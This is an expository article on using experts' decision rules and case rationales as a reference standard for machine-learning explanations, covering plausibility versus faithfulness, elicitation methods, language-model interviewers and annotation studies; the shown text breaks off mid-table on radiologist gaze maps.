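# Expert Decision Logic as a Reference Standard for Judging Machine-Learning Explanations

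## Why expert reasons are used to judge machine explanations

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, such as past loans or hospital scans, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The finished model may contain millions of numerical parameters. Its developers can inspect them all, but nobody can tell from them why the model refused a particular loan applicant. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such models. It produces machine explanations, which present, in terms people can follow, how a model works or how it reached a given output.

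A machine explanation can be wrong, so researchers need a way to check it. One way is to compare it with the reasons given by people who make the same decision for a living, such as loan officers or radiologists. The recorded reasons then serve as a reference standard, which many papers call "ground truth", although whether that term fits is disputed. This comparison is limited because the explanation has to describe the model, and an expert's reasons describe the expert or the subject matter instead.

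### What a machine explanation looks like

Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from five facts: income, existing debt, missed payments in the past year, years at the present address, and postcode. The estimate is 40%. The bank refuses anyone above 25%, so it turns the applicant down, and the applicant asks why.

The usual answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on the output. Many methods get the score by tampering with the input. In slightly simplified notation from Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, the importance of a component j is

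importance of j = f(x) − f(x without j)

where f(x) is the model's output for the original case x, and "x without j" is the same case after someone has removed or altered component j. If the risk estimate falls from 40% to 22% when the two missed payments become none, missed payments score 18 points. If it falls only to 33% when the debt shrinks to an average figure, debt scores 7. Somebody has to decide what counts as "removed" or "average", and the scores depend on that decision. For an image, the components are pixels or patches, and the scores appear as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

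A rule explains a decision with conditions rather than the scores an attribution gives. For example, the model refuses an applicant who has two or more missed payments and owes more than half a year's income. Researchers can obtain such rules by fitting a small, readable model, such as a short decision tree, to the large model's outputs, either for all applicants or only for those who resemble this one. A counterfactual explanation names a change, ideally a small one, that would have reversed the decision. For example, with one missed payment instead of two, the risk would have been 24% and the bank would have lent. An explanation can also be text, such as "The applicant recently fell behind on repayments", which a language model might write with the decision or afterwards.

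Feature attribution dominates in practice. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 70.6% had used attributions in a recent project, across 16 techniques. Research has shifted somewhat towards other methods. Of 617 papers they analysed from three large machine-learning conferences, 18% dealt mainly with attributions and 31% with concept-based explanations, which describe a model through higher-level properties such as a visual pattern.

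### Why explanations are hard to check

A bank can check its model's predictions by waiting to see whether borrowers repay, except for the applicants it refused. A hospital can compare a model's grade of a scan with a biopsy. Explanations have no comparable outcome to check against. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, traces this difficulty to the need for a true reference explanation to draw on knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. People want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

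Explanation methods often disagree. Two methods can rank the same applicant's inputs differently for the same model, and without a reference nobody can say which ranking is right. Researchers have responded by proposing many criteria for judging explanations. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a seminar report, records a talk by Timo Speith, who had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems in 160 publications. Yet in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as one of their difficulties.

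Expert reasons are a convenient standard because they often already exist. Researchers can take lesion outlines or object boxes drawn for another purpose and use them as a stand-in for human reasoning. A computer can then score their overlap with a model's explanation in seconds. The comparison is also familiar, since people judge one another's explanations by whether the reasons make sense. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of the practice, lists further motives. Supporters expect explanations that resemble human ones to be easier to understand and to make the system more trustworthy. They also take the resemblance as a sign that the model has learned the features people use and that its predictions are good.

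### Four things an explanation could match

Whether expert reasons make a suitable reference depends on what the explanation has to match, and there are at least four candidates.

One standard for judging an explanation is the model's actual process, meaning the inputs that drove the output. If a bank's model relies on postcode, a correct explanation names postcode. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly want an explanation to describe what the model does, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

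The expert's actual process is how a loan officer reaches a decision on the same file. The officer may weigh missed payments heavily, or may really be reacting to an untidy application form.

The correct reason in the domain is different again, because it consists of the facts that make borrowers default, whatever any officer believes or any model has learned. Some researchers want explanations to give this reason. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues document, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined explanations as well-founded arguments for why a conclusion is valid, and accepted that such an argument need not reflect what the model did. If a loan model refused the right people through an opaque process, Clark's kind of explanation would still set out why refusing them was sound.

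The remaining candidate is what the user needs to understand, and an explanation can satisfy all the others but miss this one. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that matches the model's decision boundary perfectly but requires a change of age or race, which no applicant can make. They also describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion in a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map provides no information about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. The natural way to test whether an explanation meets this need is to study its users. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well users believe they understand a system and how well they actually do, because the two can differ.

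Expert reasons give direct access to at most two of these targets, the expert's own process and the correct reason in the domain. They may not reveal even these, because experts can misreport how they decide and can be mistaken about their own field. They give no direct information about the model's process. A radiologist who outlines a tumour would draw the same outline whichever model later read the scan. Suppose two models both flag the scan, one because of the tumour and the other because of a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves in the corner. Accurate explanations of the two models must differ, so at least one of them has to score badly against the radiologist's outline.

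### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms for this problem come from work on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Comparing an explanation with expert reasons measures its plausibility. Other papers use different terms for much the same distinction, such as coherence and correctness.

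Either property can occur without the other. In the table below, the bank's loan officers expect missed payments to decide the case and see no reason for postcode to matter.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** the explanation names missed payments | The model relied on missed payments | The model relied on postcode |
| **Implausible:** the explanation names postcode | The model relied on postcode | The model relied on missed payments |

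The explanation is the same across each row, so a loan officer who sees only the explanation can tell which row the case belongs to, but not which column. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation method, and inspecting the explanation cannot show which. If a model has learned nonsense, a faithful explanation of it will look like nonsense. The bank would very much want to see that explanation, but it scores lower when judged against expert reasons.

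Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but doesn't reflect that reasoning, this may be the worst case. Developers can easily produce such explanations without any bad intent. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will learn to write as they do, but there is no guarantee that its explanations are related to how the model decided.

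Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better as a result, even though the highlighted words played no special part in the model's decision.

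Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot judge faithfulness directly, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They want human judgement and human-made answer keys kept out of faithfulness tests. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or they scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes. These tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Plausibility is easier to measure, which probably explains much of its popularity.

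Synthetic data with known rules offer a reference that doesn't depend on human reasons. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which parts such as the beak and wings determine the class. They remove one part at a time and record how much the trained model's output changes, which gives a reference for how much the model relies on each part. Such data lack the untidiness of real cases and involve no professional knowledge, so a good result on artificial birds is weak evidence about mammograms. Where researchers know only the rule behind the labels, the model may also have learned a different rule.

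### How often researchers rely on plausibility

In the best-known count, Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and 181 of them (58%) included a quantitative evaluation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that 68 of those 181 (37.6%) used plausibility, the most popular of the review's twelve criteria.

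That figure probably understates the reliance on human expectations. Another 33% of the 312 papers offered only individual examples, which persuade readers because they look right. Counting both groups, around 55% of the papers relied at least partly on plausibility, whether or not they measured it.

In a newer review, Dembinsky and colleagues, who last searched databases in January 2025, collected 362 publications that proposed a way of measuring explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with reference explanations attached to a dataset. The reference came from human annotation in 69 of these publications and from synthetic data in the other 50. So about 19% of the 362 publications proposed a comparison with human reasons. This doesn't show a fall from 37.6%, because the review left out papers that only reused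 an existing measure.

Moshkovitz and colleagues analyzed 617 conference papers and found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to run a user study. None of their twenty questions covered agreement with human reasons, so the analysis doesn't settle the trend either. They used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks.

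A survey of practitioners asked how they had evaluated the correctness of their explanations and allowed several answers. It had only 34 respondents, mostly academics, so the percentages are rough. Of these, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 38.2% had used sanity checks, and 35.3% had used quantitative metrics. Less excusably, 23.5% said that they had not evaluated faithfulness at all, or had assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations.

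## Getting experts to state general rules

Before researchers can score an explanation against a loan officer's reasons, they have to get the officer to state those reasons and write them down, a step called elicitation. Here they want a decision rule, a general statement of how the features of a case lead to a decision, rather than the reasons marked on one loan file or scan.

Elicitation methods range from open to structured. An open method, such as asking experts to talk while they work, lets them raise things that nobody thought to ask about, but someone must then interpret hours of talk. A structured method can yield a rule that a computer can run, but its designers must decide in advance what the expert can express.

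### Interviews and observation

Thinking aloud, in which experts talk through a job as they do it, is among the most open elicitation methods. For *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues (2015) recorded 20 endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a flexible camera) during live procedures at three Australian hospitals. They asked the doctors to describe their goals, predictions and strategies, the cues they used to navigate and spot abnormalities, and any other thoughts they were aware of. Nine later watched the footage with an interviewer and expanded on their remarks. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and, after six experts had reviewed a draft, arrived at 27 components of competence.

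The transcripts contain many usable cues. One doctor knew the camera had turned a corner because the folds of the bowel wall had started to look triangular. Another recognised the bend next to the liver by a blue tinge showing through the wall. But the doctors could report only thoughts they were aware of, and Zupanc and colleagues found that experienced endoscopists handled the instrument largely automatically. The result also depends on who codes the transcript, because spoken remarks are rarely phrased as rules.

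The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, starts from memory instead. Experts choose a hard case they handled themselves and recount it. The interviewer goes back over the story to establish the order of events, then asks at each decision what the expert noticed, what the alternatives were and what would have changed the outcome. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from a Shanghai company and Tongji University, sets out a six-field record that suits such interviews: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. The boundaries are the conditions under which the action would be wrong or outside the expert's authority. For example, a mediator of workplace injury disputes has to refer an unresolved dispute to arbitration or a court. Experts tend to leave such conditions out unless asked, so a separate field for them is a good idea.

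The obvious weakness of retold cases is hindsight. *KUPAS MASTER* warns that work records can mix what people observed at the time with explanations they added later, and retold cases surely do too. Hard cases are also unusual, so an interviewer may get a detailed account of one strange loan application and nothing about the ordinary ones.

In a repertory grid, a technique from the psychologist George Kelly, an expert looks at three cases and says how two of them are alike and differ from the third. A loan officer might say that two applicants gave a consistent account of their spending and the other didn't. "Consistent account" then becomes a scale, the officer rates every other file on it, and the interviewer picks three more files. The result is a table that rates each case on each distinction. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) notes that the method needs no predefined list of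 categories, and that builders of early expert systems used it in tools such as the Expertise Transfer System. The table shows which distinctions the officer can draw, but it doesn't give a rule for combining them into a decision or show whether the officer uses them when lending. It also omits any distinction on which the chosen files don't differ.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of procedures that break skilled work into its steps and the thinking behind them, usually by combining observation, interviews and review by other experts. Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, adapted a scripted version called PARI, short for precursor, action, result and interpretation. The expert first solves a problem on video. The interviewer then stops the recording at each action and asks what information led to it, what could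 have happened as a result, what each outcome would have meant, and what else the expert could have done. The full procedure has five rounds of such questions, and the interviewer repeats it with several experts.

Getting experts to state general rules takes a lot of time from people who have little to spare. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from a European and an American society of surgeons, describes a typical analysis as requiring more than 15 experts and three to six months.

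### What experts leave out

This effort is needed because experts leave out a lot when they simply describe what they do. Riggle and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that doctors who teach a procedure may omit 50% or more of the steps and decision points needed to perform it correctly. They also cite a comparison in which one expert gave significantly more information through cognitive task analysis than four experts who recalled the procedure freely.

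To measure what experts omit from a free description, researchers need a fuller list to compare it with. Zupanc and colleagues describe how one team built such a list for colonoscopy. Three surgeons thought aloud while teaching beginners, recalled the procedure freely afterwards, and then answered probe questions based on the recordings. The resulting list had 26 steps and 14 mental demands. Because such a list also comes from experts, it misses anything they all leave out, so the true omission rate could be higher than the measured one.

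The study by Riggle and colleagues, on inserting a central line (a catheter that runs into a large vein), gives some idea of what further experts add. One emergency physician inserted a line into a mannequin while explaining the procedure as if to a first-year trainee, then went through the video with an interviewer. The demonstration and interview took 2.5 hours in all. The researchers combined the result with published checklists, then used a questionnaire to ask 52 other doctors what information a doctor needs to perform each step correctly, what normally happens at that step and what else might happen. Thirteen qualified doctors returned the questionnaire. Three more checked the finished list while doing the procedure themselves, and moved one step.

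The final list had 29 steps, at least six more than the published lists, and 39 decision points. The 13 survey respondents added no steps but supplied most of the decision points. This suggests that one expert's account of what to do was nearly complete, but that it took many people to identify what to watch for and think about. The lack of new steps is not strong evidence of completeness, because respondents started from an already long list and had to write any additions in blank spaces at the end.

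This list has two limitations as a reference standard. Its decision points are reminders, such as to consider the proper depth of a cut, and don't include the rule for choosing the depth. The experts also all worked at one medical centre, and none mentioned manometry, a pressure check that the Mayo Clinic strongly recommends to confirm that the catheter is in a vein. Asking more of their colleagues at the same centre would probably not have revealed the omission.

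The expert systems of the 1980s reproduced an expert's decisions from hand-written if-then rules. Their builders had trouble with inconsistent rules as well as omissions. *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2021) names the difficulty of getting consistent sets of rules from experts as one of the main reasons such systems are no longer popular.

An expert's rules can conflict. A loan officer may believe both that the bank should refuse anyone with two missed payments and that it should lend to anyone who has been a customer for ten years. If a ten-year customer with two missed payments applies, the officer can decide, perhaps without noticing the conflict, but a program needs another rule to settle which of the two takes priority. The officer never had to rank the two rules before, so they may only form a ranking when the interviewer asks for one. A system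 with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that might conflict.

### From a spoken rule to one that a computer can run

One response is to ask experts for something smaller, a fast-and-frugal tree. This is a short decision tree in which every question has at least one answer that leads straight to a decision, and the last question has two. The user stops at the first answer that leads to a decision, so there are no clashing rules to reconcile. Nikitin and Kaski assume that experts either use such trees naturally or can easily produce them. They base this on psychological research on quick rules of thumb and don't test it.

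A remark in the colonoscopy transcripts shows what the conversion involves. An endoscopist had found an angioectasia, a patch of fragile blood vessels that can bleed, in a patient who had come because of a change in bowel habit. The doctor said that "if she were anaemic or anything I'd treat that". Anaemia would suggest that the patch had been bleeding. As a tree, the rule has a single question:

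1. Is the patient anaemic? If yes, treat the patch. If no, leave it alone.

The "no" branch is an inference, because the doctor hadn't quite said it. An interviewer could test the tree on the five cases below. Case 3 is the real patient. The other four are invented, and their decisions are the ones we would expect from the same doctor.

| Case | Anaemic? | Going back on drugs that reduce clotting? | Decision by the rule | Doctor's decision |
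|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Treat | Treat |
| 2 | No | No | Leave | Leave |
| 3 | No | Yes, aspirin and Plavix | Leave | **Treat** |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, aspirin | Treat | Treat |
| 5 | No | No | Leave | Leave |

The rule fails on case 3. The real doctor wondered for a moment whether to treat the patch, remembered that the patient was going back on aspirin and Plavix, and treated it. Both drugs make bleeding more likely, so a patch that had caused no trouble so far might well start to. The doctor had not mentioned this exception when stating the rule. With it, the tree has two questions:

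1. Is the patient anaemic? If yes, treat. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is the patient going back on drugs that reduce clotting? If yes, treat. If no, leave it alone.

This version is a fast-and-frugal tree and gets all five cases right, but it is still a guess. The patient was going back on two drugs, and nobody knows whether aspirin alone would have been enough. Case 4 can't settle that, because an anaemic patient never reaches question 2. The interviewer would have to ask the doctor about a made-up sixth patient who is on aspirin but not anaemic. The words "or anything" suggest that the doctor had other exceptions in mind.

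Without case 3, the original rule would have scored four out of four. Looking for cases where a rule is likely to fail is useful because even many ordinary cases may not reveal its flaws.

### Rules written on a model's mistakes

Nikitin and Kaski build this search for failures into the procedure, except that the failures are the model's. Their starting point was a telecom company whose maintenance experts turned out, to the researchers' surprise, to be able to state their rules of thumb. A trained model makes predictions on new cases, and the user looks through some of them for mistakes. For each mistake the user supplies a rule as well as the right answer. The method then adds the rules to the model in two steps. In slightly simplified notation, the rules first form a classifier of their own:

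C_rules(x) = σ( Σ θᵢ · fᵢ(x) · sim(xᵢ, x) )

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of rule i on case x, and xᵢ is the mistake that prompted the rule. The term sim(xᵢ, x) measures how similar the two cases are, so that a rule can count for more near the case it came from. The weight θᵢ comes from training on data, and σ squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A weighted average then joins this classifier to the original one:

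C(x) = α · C_data(x) + (1 − α) · C_rules(x)

Suppose the original classifier puts a machine's risk of breaking down at 0.3 and the rules put it at 0.9. The combined score is 0.60 with α = 0.5 and 0.39 with α = 0.85. If the alarm goes off at 0.5, the rules change the decision only with the smaller α.

In the first user study, ten people wrote rules to separate two classes of points on a plot. In the training data, one class lay on the left and the other on the right. In the test data, which lay higher up, the sides were swapped. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that here draws one straight line, had learned the original arrangement and got 0% of the test points right. With the rules from all ten participants it got 99.8%, and its accuracy on the training data hardly suffered. (In a simulation with 40 artificial experts, accuracy on the test data rose from 0.5% to 88%.)

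The results were less even when each participant's rules were used alone. Test accuracy reached 98.5% or more for seven participants, about 50% for two, and only 1.5% for one.

The comparison with ordinary feedback also somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules. When the model was given correct labels instead, it reached 99.5% on the test data but fell to 0.5% on the training data. No straight line can separate all four groups of points, so the logistic regression could not fit the new labels without losing accuracy on the training data. Most of the participants' rules had two levels of conditions, which this plot requires. A small decision tree trained on the same labels might have done just as well without any human rules.

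The second study used real text. The researchers trained a model to tell positive from negative film reviews, then applied it to reviews on 25 other topics, such as electronics and groceries. Ten participants saw each review with its correct class and the model's prediction, and wrote a rule that would help predict the correct class. They produced 139 rules for positive reviews and 142 for negative ones. Some checked only whether the text contained a word such as "funny", while others used search patterns that matched variants of "it's the best". With α at around 0.85, the rules beat both no feedback and label feedback on most topics. On four topics, for some value of α, they beat even a model trained on that topic. The choice of α made a large difference, and Nikitin and Kaski leave how to choose it in advance to later work.

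These tests evaluate the rules only as training input. A rule can improve a classifier without describing how anybody thinks, so the good results do not show that the rules capture the participants' reasoning. If anything, the set-up made that less likely, because participants knew the correct class before they wrote the rule and were asked to find a pattern that predicts it, not to report how they had judged the review themselves. Someone who immediately understands a sarcastic review may still write a rule about the word "funny". The rules also cover only cases that the model got wrong, so they would have large gaps as a reference standard for its other decisions.

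### Editing rules beside the model's own

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, let people write whole decision trees. They began by watching 14 university students build trees for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. All the students managed it, and most preferred a tree that followed their own logic to a more accurate one. They had trouble choosing numerical cutoffs. A student might be sure that age matters for income but not know where to put the cutoff. Seeing an accuracy score on the screen also influenced them. One student said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". A study meant to record how people think should probably hide the score.

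The researchers then built CoExplain, a program that converts a user's tree into a neural network and back. Each question in the tree becomes a pair of units in the network, one for yes and one for no. Further units combine the answers along a branch by computing max(0, p + q − 1), which equals 1 only if both p and q are 1. Training then improves the network by reducing three quantities together:

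L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_topology

L_data is the error on the training data. L_behaviour measures how much the improved tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree, and L_topology penalises the number of edits between the two trees. Users set the weights λ_b and λ_t with sliders, and can accept the improved tree, reject it or adopt parts of it.

In the main study, 43 participants worked on the same three prediction tasks. To give everyone the same background knowledge, the researchers gave participants a guideline rule derived from one part of the data. They trained the AI on another part so that it would differ from the guideline. One group could only read the AI's tree, a second could write and edit trees without help, and a third could also ask CoExplain for improvements.

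| | Read only (15 people) | Edit alone (14) | Edit with CoExplain (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' correct predictions of the AI's output, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| The same, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| The same, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it first learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
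| Edits separating the AI's tree from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing time | – | 7.18 min | 3.36 min |

People who had written the rules understood the AI much better, as expected, since they were predicting the output of their own tree. Writing rules alone lowered accuracy by 19 points on the original data, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss. The accuracy gains on the guideline data are less certain because the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant there.

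The edit counts matter most for a reference standard. Trees written with CoExplain differed from the guideline about twice as much as trees people wrote alone, and participants accepted about 90% of the tool's suggested edits. The finished tree is therefore partly machine-written, and scoring the machine's explanations against it would partly compare the machine with itself. Saving the tree as it stood before the first suggestion would be safer.

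The participants were students, most of whom had no special knowledge of the tasks, and the trees had at most four levels. Chen and colleagues leave for future work the question of how domain experts would use such a tool.

### Games that collect reasons

Typing rules is tedious, so some researchers have turned elicitation into a game. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, modified Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds to record the player's explanation. Speech recognition turned the explanation into text, which players could correct immediately or in a final review. In sessions of about 36 minutes, 60 players produced more than 2,000 pairs of actions and explanations.

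The design solves the problem of matching each think-aloud remark to the decision it belongs to. But players spoke after they had moved, so they may have come up with their reasons during the pause. Each reason also covers only a single move, so somebody would still have to generalise the reasons into rules. Ehsan and colleagues instead used the pairs to train a language generator, so that a game-playing program could justify its moves as a person would. They state that these justifications need not reveal how the program decided.

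In other games, players name the features that distinguish one thing from another, much as they would in a repertory grid. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier two-player game of this kind. One player tries to identify a hidden picture by asking yes-or-no questions about its features, while the other answers and outlines each guessed feature on the image. The questions show which features people consider distinctive.

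Their own game, Deep Reveal, shows a player a small part of an image. The player guesses what the image is, uncovering more of it if necessary, and then types the features that led to the guess. To allow for unreliable players, the researchers score each label by the number of times players gave it, minus 0.1 for each hint they had used, and count labels that came only from wrong guesses a quarter as much. With 210 players, mostly engineering students, they set out to label 1,954 partial views of 50 images. Some labels didn't match the view. For one view of a church that showed mainly sky, players typed "steeple", presumably because they were thinking about the church they had just recognised. Players also struggled to name parts of things they didn't know well, which is a reason to recruit experts for specialised images.

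The labels from Deep Reveal would make a poor reference standard even with expert players. The visible parts of each image come from the neural network's internal maps, so players can name only features in regions to which the network already responds. This suits the game's purpose of putting the network's features into words. In the two-player game, no model limits what players can ask about.

### Language models as interviewers

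Good interviewers are scarce, and a language model can ask questions at any time. In *Data Therapist*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 question experts about their own datasets. The program inspects the data, asks, for example, how they were collected and what they are for, and checks new answers against earlier ones for contradictions. Eight experts from fields such as accounting and molecular biology took part in pairs. One member of each pair spent 45 minutes with the program, and the other then graded the resulting record and generally rated it highly. The record contains background facts about the data, which can help in interpreting a rule, but no decision rules.

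The models seem to manage the conversation well enough. In *LLMREI* (2025), which compares language models with human interviewers in software requirements interviews, about half of the models' questions depended strongly on what the person had said before. Raters judged the models' communication skills to be slightly better than the humans'. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) argues that, besides asking fluent questions, an interviewer has to judge when and how deeply to probe, depending on how much the person knows.

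In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), interview transcripts did little to help GPT-5 predict people's choices. Language models interviewed 46 ordinary adults for about an hour each, asking ten core questions and three to five follow-ups that depended on the answers. The participants then decided 25 moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 scored 0.400 when predicting their choices from the transcripts and 0.392 without them, while guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, GPT-5 scored about the same with the adaptive follow-ups (0.402) as with the fixed ones (0.394).

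Su and colleagues then had another model look for the source of the errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's actual choice from the alternatives. The interviews helped GPT-5 guess people's personality types, but didn't contain the information needed to predict their decisions. The result doesn't apply directly to experts, because professional decisions differ from moral dilemmas and an interview with a loan officer would ask about loans. But it suggests that asking what a person is like is a poor substitute for asking about the decisions themselves.

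A language model apparently can't replace the interview by writing the rules from general knowledge. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes a team whose way of deciding wasn't written down in any document. The model proposed three reasonable rules for combining the team's criteria, but they weren't the ones the team used.

Results are better when the model is given examples of what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a tutor replies to a pupil's maths mistake. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, to draw up a three-step framework for such replies. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts'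 decision steps. When GPT-4o then replied to new mistakes, it scored 0.246 points higher on a ten-point scale with the extracted steps than with the interview-based framework. Steps that the model had written without being given any conversations produced no such advantage. Human novices who received the extracted steps also came 0.517 points closer to the experts' scores than those who received the interview-based framework.

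GPT-4o scored the replies in both experiments. Most of the advantage was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The extracted steps include explicit instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while encouragement is only one of several options in the experts' framework.

The title of the paper claims more than this. GPT-4o's replies with the extracted steps also outscored the experts' own replies, by 0.675 points, so a high score can't be evidence that the steps describe the experts. The steps may instead be advice that improves on what the experts do. Testing whether they explain the experts would require checking how closely each set of steps predicts the replies the tutors gave.

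## Recording reasons on individual cases

Most machine explanations describe one output, such as the refusal of one loan applicant. The closest human counterpart is a rationale, the evidence or reasons a person gives for one decision. Researchers collect rationales by asking annotators, who may be experts or paid members of the public, to record their reasons on each case in a set.

Experts can record their reasons on individual cases in six main ways. For each kind of record, the table lists the machine explanation that suits it best and what the record tends to miss.

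| What the annotator does | Machine explanation to compare | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights words | Feature attribution over words | Absent information, combinations of words, background knowledge |
| Outlines image regions | Saliency map | Why a region matters, and the absence of anything abnormal |
| Ranks or weights the columns of a table | Feature attribution over columns | Which values matter, and combinations of columns |
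| Looks at an image while a tracker records gaze | Saliency map | Whether a spot counted for the decision, against it or not at all |
| Writes free text | Written explanation, or another kind once someone has coded the text | Whatever the writer doesn't think of or can't put into words |
| Fills in a template of reasoning steps | Step-by-step explanation from a language model | Decisions that the expert didn't reach in steps |

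### Words and image regions

Highlights are easy to compare with a feature attribution because both pick out words in the same text. But annotators can't highlight information that the text leaves out. In one task from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators read "There is a little girl running on the beach" and decide whether it follows that the girl is two years old. The natural answer is that it neither follows nor conflicts, because the sentence doesn't give her age. No word in the sentence expresses that reason, so the form has a box for a written one.

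Highlights also lose the connection between words. *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) discusses the sentence "women are terrible drivers". An annotator can mark "women" and "terrible drivers", but the sentence is sexist because it applies a stereotype to all women. A reader must already know the stereotype to see why those words matter.

An outline around an object in an image treats every part of the object as equally important. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) tried to capture differences in importance by pooling marks from ten crowd workers, who each circled the areas that best explained the object in a picture. They overlaid the ten drawings and scored each area by the share of workers who had circled it, so a cat's face circled by nine workers would score 0.9 and a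 tail circled by two would score 0.2. They made these graded maps for 1,100 images and pooled highlights in the same way for 400 texts.

They then tested the maps on 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of an image network to show which areas raised the score for a class. Each saliency map got one score for its similarity to the graded map and another for its similarity to a plain outline of the animal. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.896. The outline, which takes less work to draw, would therefore rank the saliency maps in much the same order, although the scores differed significantly.

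Another 200 workers rated how well the saliency maps explained the object in the picture. Their ratings correlated at 0.428 with the scores from the graded maps and 0.268 with those from the outlines. Annotators had tended to circle faces, and the raters probably looked for faces too. Even so, the graded-map scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in ratings. The ratings were also an imperfect standard, because raters penalized maps less for spilling onto the background than for missing part of the animal.

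A more serious limitation is that Mohseni and colleagues deleted every part of the drawings that fell outside the object, to correct for unsteady mouse movements. If an annotator recognised a boat partly by the water around it, this would remove the water from the recorded rationale. A model that also relied on the water would then score badly.

### Gaze

An eye tracker records where experts look without requiring them to mark or say anything, so it might capture evidence they couldn't report. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used recordings of five radiologists who had read the same 91 chest X-rays while dictating their reports. The researchers drew a blurred spot wherever a radiologist's gaze had rested, giving longer looks more weight. They compared the resulting heatmaps with saliency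 maps from networks trained to assign 14 labels to X-rays.

Radiologists look mostly at the lung area, whatever is wrong with the patient. To correct for this habit, the researchers subtracted each map's similarity to the average gaze across all the X-rays:

corrected score = r(map, gaze on this X-ray) − r(map, average gaze)

Here r is the correlation between two maps. In the table below, "gaze on this X-ray" is the average of four radiologists.

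| Map | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| A plain outline of the lung area | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| The best Grad-CAM map after correction | 0.343 | 0.029 |

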